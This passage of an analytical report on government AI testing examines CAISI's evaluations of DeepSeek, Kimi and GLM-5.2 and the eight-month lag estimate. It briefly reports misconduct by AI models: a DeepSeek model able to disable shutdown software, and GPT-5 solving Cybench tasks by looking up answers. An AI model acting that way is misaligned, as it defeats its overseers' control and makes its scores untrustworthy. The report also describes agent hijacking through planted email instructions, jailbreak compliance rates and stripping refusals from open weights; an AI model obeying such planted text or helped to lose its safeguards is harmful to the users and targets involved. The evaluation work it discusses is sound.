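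A fixed level has to be maintained, however. The guide warns that the best models may all score too highly for a test to distinguish between them, and that models may have been trained on the questions. Testers then have to write new questions, which makes it harder to compare scores from year to year. They also have to decide what the level means, because a model that scores 50 might be dangerous when used by a trained chemist but harmless when used by a beginner.

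### Who the unnamed user might be

One objection is that a tester who doesn't name a user may still have a novice or a criminal in mind. Some evidence supports this. UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the skill a person would need to complete them, and its examples of people at these levels include opportunistic criminals and ransomware developers. It also plans uplift studies of less-skilled people on cyber tasks. In 2025, several AI companies strengthened their safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

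UK AISI can reply that it tests for skilled attackers too. It found that quick automated tests often miss a model's full capabilities and don't represent a more sophisticated attacker, so it also uses "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists work with a model to find its limits and see how little human help it needs. UK AISI therefore varies the user by skill instead of nationality. This is a good answer for many cyberattacks but a less complete one for biology, because a few experts lack the laboratories and budget of a government program. UK AISI also withholds the methods of its high-risk tests, so outsiders can't easily check what kind of user it has in mind.

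In practice, institutes consider intent before and after a neutral test. This answers another objection, that neutral testing ignores intent, which was the starting point of the case for watching adversaries. The network's members suggested ranking risks partly by likelihood, which is hard to estimate for an attack without some idea of who wants to carry one out. UK AISI develops its cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre and its criminal ones with the Home Office, the police and national security partners. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute, INESIA, advises testers with limited resources to begin by asking which decision their work will inform, and for whom.

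Actor-neutral texts can also mention states when the evidence points to them. The International AI Safety Report's key findings, reprinted by barnoldlaw (2026), refer to "state-associated groups" alongside other malicious actors who use AI in cyber operations. So the objection fails against the tests themselves, but it shows that somebody has to think about adversaries before choosing what to test.

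The objection that a neutral score treats an ally's weapons program like an enemy's is harder to answer. American planners would care a great deal whether a model was speeding up nuclear work in Britain or in North Korea. International law supports neutral testing for biological and chemical weapons, since treaties ban them for nearly every country, allies included. But the main nuclear treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, and no comparable treaty bans cyber weapons.

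The best reply is that governments and companies can separate friends from enemies later, when they decide who gets access. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to their models. This works only while a model stays closed, because nobody can give an ally special access to public weights. For open-weight models, then, a score that ignores the user's nationality is close to what a government needs. The user's identity matters more for closed models, where governments and developers have the most control.

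### Where Britain takes sides

UK AISI is neutral about who might attack, but not about whom it protects. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle promised to share the institute's research with allies and called on "the democratic world" to maintain its leadership in AI. The institute's criminal misuse team studies threats to British citizens. On chemistry and biology, the institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

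The AI Security Institute has since moved closer to the center of government and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. In October 2026, Narayan wanted Britain to become "one of the hardest countries in the world to attack" with AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). At the time, the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with their developers and the US government.

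Some critics disliked this direction from the start. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defense and national security. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that such systems carry serious risks of their own, including weaknesses that hackers could exploit. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the government was pivoting from "safety" to "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that the institute had focused on security all along.

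This dispute is mostly about which harms deserve attention. UK AISI dropped bias from its work, but it could do that and still test every country's models for weapons risks in the same way. Failing to test every country's models would be a more serious problem for its neutrality. Remler observes that its published work covered only American systems until 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's instruction of February 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does include open models, but it doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which countries they came from.

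The network is also not global. China attended the Bletchley summit but was not among the founding members, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. Chinese testers can read the network's guide, but China had no part in agreeing on it. Burnham has since offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, without naming any, and plans to seek an agreement on AI safety through the G20, which includes China.

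Britain's loyalties are compatible with testing for everyone's misuse. They are more likely to affect which results it publishes and whom it tells first.

### Where the two framings disagree

Supporters of the two framings disagree about whether comparing countries' models reveals anything about weapons risk or only shows which country is ahead. They also disagree about whether testers can measure that risk without specifying who the user is. If testers cannot, they may need a separate measure for state weapons programs. It is also unclear how far one government can trust another's results when both keep their most sensitive tests secret.

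## What the 2025 American evaluation of DeepSeek measured

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, with four American models. According to Axios, it was the first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models by any government agency. CAISI did the work under the AI Action Plan, which required it to evaluate Chinese frontier models.

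The evaluation was adversary-centered in both its choice of models and its standard of comparison. Most of the results concern performance, cost, censorship and the safety of the models' own users. The tests of hacking ability and of how readily the models obeyed malicious requests are the two parts that bear on weapons. Their results have opposite implications for risk, because the DeepSeek models were less capable than the best American ones but much more obedient.

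### Performance and cost

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, but the other three American models are closed.

CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public, and CAISI built others with academics and other federal agencies. In Cybench, a public hacking test, a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and find hidden text. In SWE-bench Verified, it has to fix real problems in published software. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore describe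 the models themselves, not what happens to data that users send to China.

When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model that November, it also listed scores for most of the same models on eight of the benchmarks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
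| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
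| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

The best American model beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, by 33.5 points on Cybench and 30 on CVE-Bench, but by only about 12 on SWE-bench Verified and just over 1 on MMLU-Pro. The gap also depended on which American model CAISI compared with V3.1. V3.1 did better than Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and better than gpt-oss on everything except hacking.

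NIST wrote that the best American model won on "almost every benchmark", but Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that it won all the tests.

DeepSeek had a reputation for being cheap, so the cost result was more of a surprise. GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI counted the cost of completing the whole task, which can be high despite a low list price if a model needs more attempts or more text. The result is useful to a company choosing a model but has little to do with weapons. An attacker who expects to steal millions of dollars is unlikely to change plans over a 35 percent difference in computing costs.

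### Hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship and downloads

AI agents often read emails, websites and files from strangers. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions in such material to divert the agent from its task. For instance, a user might ask an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to someone else.

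R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents based on it were still, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one test Ticong describes, the original R1 tried to send two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

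The victim in these tests is whoever relies on the agent. A hospital that used a DeepSeek agent to sort its mail would have had good reason to worry about the results, whatever the attacker's nationality. But the tests don't show that the model would help anyone build a better cyber weapon.

The jailbreak tests come closer to measuring misuse by the user. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Ticong reports a similarly large gap, with ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models. Those figures probably differ because they count a somewhat different set of results.

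CAISI also built a test of political censorship, which concerns influence rather than weapons. CAISI asked the models about sensitive subjects and counted how often their answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American ones. V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. Since CAISI ran the weights itself, the censorship must be in the model and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

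Finally, CAISI measured adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight comparison model received in its first month.

Adoption matters for weapons risks because more people can misuse a model that has spread widely. But download counts don't separate legitimate users from malicious ones, and other developers' models were spreading too. CAISI reported in December 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had about 10 percent as many first-month downloads from Hugging Face as R1, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. If both figures are right, gpt-oss, an American model, had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as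 R1.

### Which results bear on weapons

NIST's announcement doesn't report any results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware and CAISI's later reports name most of the 13 performance benchmarks, and none of those named is an uplift study. They are sets of questions and tasks that a model attempts by itself.

Of these benchmarks, GPQA comes closest to the subject of chemical or biological weapons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The test involves no laboratory work and isn't about weapons, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be useless to someone trying to grow a pathogen.

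Even so, the GPQA scores deserved more attention than they got. R1-0528 scored 81.3 percent and Opus 4 scored 78.8. Concern about biological weapons led several AI companies to strengthen their safeguards that year. A DeepSeek model with roughly similar scientific knowledge and much weaker safeguards was therefore a good candidate for a proper biological evaluation. The public results don't show what such an evaluation would have found.

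NIST's announcement doesn't list the subjects of the malicious requests. Ticong mentions phishing, instructions for malware and "other restricted uses". Phishing and malware are cyber subjects, and much phishing is ordinary fraud. The 94 percent therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of questions about nerve agents or viruses that R1-0528 would answer. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has separate safeguard tests for cyber and biology, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

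A private test from early 2025 covered a wider range of subjects. The technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a collection whose categories include cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. SecurityWeek reported that every attempt on R1 succeeded. But with 50 prompts spread over so many subjects, the test provided little evidence about chemical weapons in particular. It too measured whether the model would answer, not whether the answer would help.

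The evaluation is much more informative about hacking, where CAISI measured capability directly. DeepSeek's models were well behind GPT-5, and also behind gpt-oss on both hacking tests in the table. Among the downloadable models in the comparison, the American gpt-oss had the highest hacking scores, so an actor-neutral institute looking for the open model that could do the most damage in a cyberattack would have started with it.

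### Why compliance is not a measure of weapons risk

When a model complies with a malicious request, its answer increases the danger only if it is accurate, the person who asked can use it, and it is better than what they could have found elsewhere.

A beginner may not notice that one step of a chemical procedure is wrong, and the mistake could ruin the whole attempt. Even a correct procedure won't help someone who lacks the equipment or practical skill to follow it. If the same procedure is in a library book, the model has only saved the reader time. That can matter, especially in cyberattacks, but it is a much smaller gain than a new ability.

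One can write this as a rough multiplication:

new help = requests × share answered × share of answers that are accurate and usable × share of those unavailable elsewhere.

CAISI's jailbreak test measured only the share answered. Suppose that people send 100 malicious requests to each of two models. The first answers 94 percent of them, but only 20 percent of its answers are accurate and usable, and only 10 percent of those contain anything the person couldn't have found with a search engine. The second answers 8 percent, but it is much more capable, so the other two shares are 90 percent and 50 percent. The results are

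100 × 0.94 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 1.9

100 × 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 3.6.

The second model gives almost twice as much new help, although it refuses 92 of 100 requests. All the numbers except the two compliance rates are invented, so the example is not evidence about DeepSeek or its rivals, and different numbers could reverse the order. But it shows that compliance rates alone are not enough to rank the models by danger.

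The compliance rates also exaggerate the difference for a persistent user, who can rephrase a request after a refusal. If each new attempt had a separate 8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent in this way, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. But a low compliance rate on a single attempt offers less protection than it seems to.

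CAISI has since acknowledged this limit explicitly, describing its 2026 biology safeguard test as one of "compliance and detail, not accuracy". Compliance still matters, because someone who only types questions gets no help from a model that always refuses. To estimate weapons risk, testers need to combine compliance results with a measure of how good the answers are, and preferably with an uplift study.

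### What open weights do to a refusal rate

CAISI's 2026 safeguard tests use only prompts, but users can also train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so CAISI treats its results for such models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. The same reasoning applies to the 2025 results. If someone altered the weights, R1-0528's compliance rate of 94 percent and another open model's much lower rate could both rise to nearly 100 percent.

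Developers can also add safeguards to an open model. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. A refusal rate therefore describes one copy of an open model in one setup, and other copies may behave quite differently.

OpenAI took a different approach when it studied the risks of releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. They assumed that a determined attacker would get past the model's refusals and asked what capabilities the attacker would then have. That is a better question for assessing weapons risk, and testers could ask it about a DeepSeek model in the same way.

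The 94 percent figure is still useful to a company that plans to put a DeepSeek model in a public chatbot. Customers can type whatever they like but can't change the weights, so the company needs to know how easily they could prompt the model into producing something harmful. The figure also matters for casual misusers who wouldn't bother to alter a model. It matters least for a state weapons program, which has the staff to remove any safeguards.

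A model that refuses fewer requests is not always worse for security. Hugging Face found this when it turned to GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion by an OpenAI model. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warned that assumptions about models' national origin and guardrails would obscure this lesson.

### What Lutnick concluded

In the press release, Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek far behind. He called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

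The hacking results support the first claim well. The best American model solved nearly twice as many Cybench tasks as V3.1. But "far behind" poorly describes the results on general knowledge and on a science test where two DeepSeek models beat Opus 4.

The second claim goes further than the evidence. The hijacking results are a good reason not to give an agent based on one of these DeepSeek models access to a company's email without strong protections. But CAISI tested models from only one Chinese developer, which is not enough to condemn foreign AI in general, since a French or Canadian model might have done better or worse.

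In a post on X that Tom's Hardware quotes, Lutnick added that letting adversaries control AI poses serious security risks. But CAISI tested copies of DeepSeek's models on computers that weren't DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek doesn't control such copies. A hidden trigger could give a developer some influence over them, but NIST's announcement doesn't report finding one.

Lutnick's two claims are also in tension when applied to weapons. If DeepSeek's models are much worse at hacking, they are less useful to an attacker who can get a better model. They could still be more dangerous in the hands of an attacker whom American companies have shut out, but that depends on access and safeguards rather than on who dominates.

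NIST wrote more cautiously than the Commerce Secretary, saying that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. The evaluators described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

Supporters of a tougher policy were less cautious. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed earlier warnings about Chinese models, and he compared their spread to "Huawei on steroids".

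### Criticism of the methods

Hartford made the most detailed criticism in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes "uncensored" models, which are meant to refuse fewer requests, and so has a stake in the argument, but several of the objections are worth taking seriously.

One criticism is that CAISI left out well-known open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. Hartford suspects that open models generally have weaker safeguards than closed ones. If so, CAISI may have presented a difference between open and closed models as one between China and America. Hartford is wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since it included gpt-oss. But NIST's announcement gives a single jailbreak figure for the American reference models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did. Hartford says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak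 but gives no figures.

The Cisco test offers a partial answer because it included Llama, another open model. Only R1 failed every time, so Llama must have resisted at least one of the 50 attempts. That is some evidence that openness doesn't entirely explain R1's failures, though Llama may have resisted only one attempt.

The American selection was also narrow, with all four models coming from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hansen, in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, noted the absence of Elon Musk's xAI model Grok, which had a record of generating misinformation and hateful language. The 8 percent figure therefore covers only two companies' models and could have been higher for American models as a whole. On the Chinese side, Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, that same week.

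Hartford also complains that CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias. This is a fair objection to the censorship results but irrelevant to the weapons results. The complaint about private benchmarks is partly fair. Outsiders can't reproduce a private test, but developers can't train their models on its questions either, and many of the performance benchmarks were public. Hartford also says that CAISI provided no methodology for the cost comparison. That seems too strong, since CAISI later referred readers to an appendix of the same report for its method of weighting tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

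Cheating may also have affected the comparison, but only slightly. In a separate analysis of its Cybench tests, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if GPT-5 had tried each task only once, removing three successes would lower its score by 7.5 percentage points, leaving it about 26 points ahead of V3.1.

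### The best defense

Companies were already adopting DeepSeek's models quickly, and governments had published very little about them. UK AISI had published only on American systems, and CAISI's early findings on R1 had stayed internal. The public comparison, though imperfect, was a real improvement. A company considering a DeepSeek agent in October 2025 could learn from it that the agent would be unusually easy to hijack, which mathematics scores would not have shown.

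CAISI's choice of American models is also defensible for this purpose, because a buyer deciding between DeepSeek and the leading alternatives wants to know how those products compare. The choice is harder to defend as a way of measuring weapons risk, for which the natural comparisons are other open models and people working without a model.

Some evidence also suggests that CAISI didn't design its methods to make Chinese models look worse. Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it found the model more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

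DeepSeek's safeguards have also changed since 2025. In October 2026, a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in the company's latest model than in earlier versions, although the model could still disable software intended to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Concordia AI published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) a month later. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment but had no right to revise or veto the findings. The 94 percent figure comes from a test of a model from May 2025, not of DeepSeek's current models.

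## What the American evaluations of Chinese models in 2026 measured

After the DeepSeek comparison, CAISI published three more evaluations of Chinese models on its own: a short one of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and a longer one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that July. The best-known result, an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, comes mostly from general tests of programming, reasoning, science and mathematics. Some of the hacking tests and a biology safeguard test are relevant to weapons, but none of the evaluations measured whether a model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

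### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI tested it on the same eight benchmarks as in the table of DeepSeek's 2025 scores. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

Some of the scores don't fit that description well. Kimi solved 50.5 percent of the tasks in the hacking test CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7 percent for V3.1, although the two tied at 40 percent on Cybench. Kimi now led the open-weight models in the comparison on CVE-Bench, while the American gpt-oss still led on Cybench. On one of the mathematics tests, Kimi scored 93.1 percent, slightly above GPT-5.

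CAISI also repeated its censorship test with a larger set of questions. Kimi's answers matched about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI reported no tests of hijacking or malicious requests, so its evaluation provides no evidence about Kimi's safeguards.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. It ran the downloaded weights on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science test GPQA to check it had set up the model correctly.

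Several of the benchmarks were new since 2025. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, the same kind of task as in Cybench. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. FrontierScience contains difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles. The table gives the rounded percentage scores, along with those CAISI later reported for GLM-5.2.

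| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
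| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. On the other six benchmarks the gap was 7 points or less. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. It interpreted DeepSeek's own figures as showing that V4 Pro matched American models only two months old.

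DeepSeek claimed less than that contrast suggests. In its technical paper, the company acknowledged trailing the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Its estimate therefore differed from the American government's by a few months.

V4 Pro cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

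### How CAISI calculates the lag

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. Suppose two students sit different papers. One gets 70 percent on an easy paper and the other gets 60 percent on a hard one. To compare them fairly, an examiner has to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It then proceeds as follows:

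1. It collects the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, old and new.
2. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the results. Each of the five subjects gets equal weight, as does each benchmark within a subject.
3. It plots the models' abilities against their release dates. A model counts as part of its country's frontier if it beats every earlier model from that country.
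4. It fits a straight line through each country's frontier models.
5. It reads the lag from the horizontal distance between the lines, which shows how much earlier American models reached a given level.

The chance that a model succeeds at a task depends only on the difference between its ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 50 percent when the two are equal.

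For its charts CAISI converts abilities into points like those of chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so

1260 − 800 = 460 points

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which means that GPT-5.5 succeeds 14 times out of 15, or about 93 percent of the time. The same multiplier has different effects on easier and harder tasks:

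| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Converting points to months requires an estimate of how fast American models are improving. GPT-5, which nearly equals V4 Pro, came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 followed about eight and a half months later. Between those releases, the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points, which is only about two weeks of progress at that rate.

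The size of the gap can change a lot while the lag in months stays about the same. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, which gave it about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on a given task. GPT-5.5, released 11 weeks later, had 14 times V4 Pro's odds. V4 Pro was roughly eight months behind either way, because the lag depends mainly on when American models passed its level and much less on how far they have advanced since.

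### From months to weapons

None of the nine benchmarks measures work on chemical or biological weapons. Three are mathematics tests, two cover ordinary programming, and one consists of abstract puzzles. The hacking challenges are relevant to cyber weapons, although they are exercises on practice systems. The other two, FrontierScience and GPQA, include chemistry and biology but consist of exam-style problems.

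On those two science tests, V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. The lag in scientific knowledge may therefore have been much shorter than eight months, or the tests may have been too easy to show a difference between the models. Either way, an official who assumed that China was eight months behind in biology would have been relying on results mostly from other subjects.

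Turning a lag into a forecast about weapons would take at least four more pieces of information:

- results on tasks that resemble the weapons work in question, such as diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure;
- a score on those tasks above which a model gives dangerous help to a particular kind of user, preferably based on an uplift study;
- the date when an American model passed that score;
- the lag on those same tasks.

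With all four, defenders could estimate when a Chinese model would pass the danger level, but they could not estimate that date from the lag if no such level had been set.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why the lag should be measured on the relevant tasks. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, but in hacking it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. A security team that planned around the overall lag would have expected these hacking abilities about two months too late.

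### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, concluding that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it performed well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

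The assessment included ExploitBench, a hacking test much closer to real weapons work than capture-the-flag challenges. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and asked it to build the most powerful exploit it could. The model could earn credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available credit, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview.

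An attacker would also have to find either a flaw or computers whose owners hadn't yet installed the patch, and then get the exploit to the target. But attackers can often find unpatched computers, so a model that can turn a published patch into a working exploit could save them a lot of skilled labor. Defenders in any country could use this result.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each situation and hid them in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

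The cyber safeguard results depended on how CAISI phrased the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't state one. An attacker who knows this has no reason to mention the purpose. CAISI and UK AISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploits just as readily.

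### The biology safeguard test

For biology, CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive questions. It used other models as graders to measure how often a model complied fully, and it counted keywords from a list prepared for each question to measure how much relevant detail the answers contained.

GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models tested. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed than those it gave to direct requests.

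CAISI says the benchmark measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so even an answer with a high score for detail may be wrong. Suppose someone asks how to revive a dying sourdough starter, and the keywords are "flour", "water", "temperature" and "feeding". An answer that mentions all four would get full marks for detail even if it recommended boiling the starter, which would kill it.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters and tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters. This is a fair comparison of what users get, since someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home won't install a filter to block their own questions. But it doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less often than the American developers trained theirs to.

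Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal signal associated with refusing and suppresses it. CAISI warned of such methods but didn't test altered copies. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China said that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

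A small criminal group could afford that price, so CAISI's biology test measured the part of the risk that a determined attacker can change most easily. An attacker would find it much harder to improve the accuracy of the answers, which the published assessment doesn't cover. CAISI might have good reason to keep accuracy results private, because malicious users could use them to choose which model to download. But the published results don't show whether GLM-5.2 is more or less useful for biological weapons than an American model.

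### How reliable is the lag?

The most detailed criticism of the eight-month figure comes from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models. They attribute the large gap to three benchmarks: the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its results on the rest. PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

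The equal weighting of subjects makes these benchmarks especially important. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each in the V4 Pro evaluation, so each would get a fifth of the total weight. PortBench would get a tenth, as one of two software benchmarks. If CAISI applied its rule to the nine benchmarks alone, the weight of the disputed three would be

20% + 20% + 10% = 50%.

The mathematics tests would get another fifth of the weight, but V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95 percent on all of them, so the results show little about the gap between the two models.

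CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't choose tests because V4 Pro did badly on them. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to put in its own paper. Committing in advance protects well against cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that a hacking test should count three times as much as a mathematics test. Someone worried about cyberattacks would give the hacking test even more weight, and someone worried about nerve agents might give it none.

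The estimated hacking score is probably a minor problem. Item response theory can compare test-takers who answered different questions, although fewer answers make the estimate less precise. How CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 also matters little, because it scored every model the same way.

The PortBench results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell from 74 percent on the public SWE-bench Verified to 44 percent on PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini fell by almost the same amount, from 73 to 41 percent. V4 Pro's drop therefore doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek trained the model on public test questions. PortBench may be a harder test that separates the strongest models from the rest, whatever country they come from.

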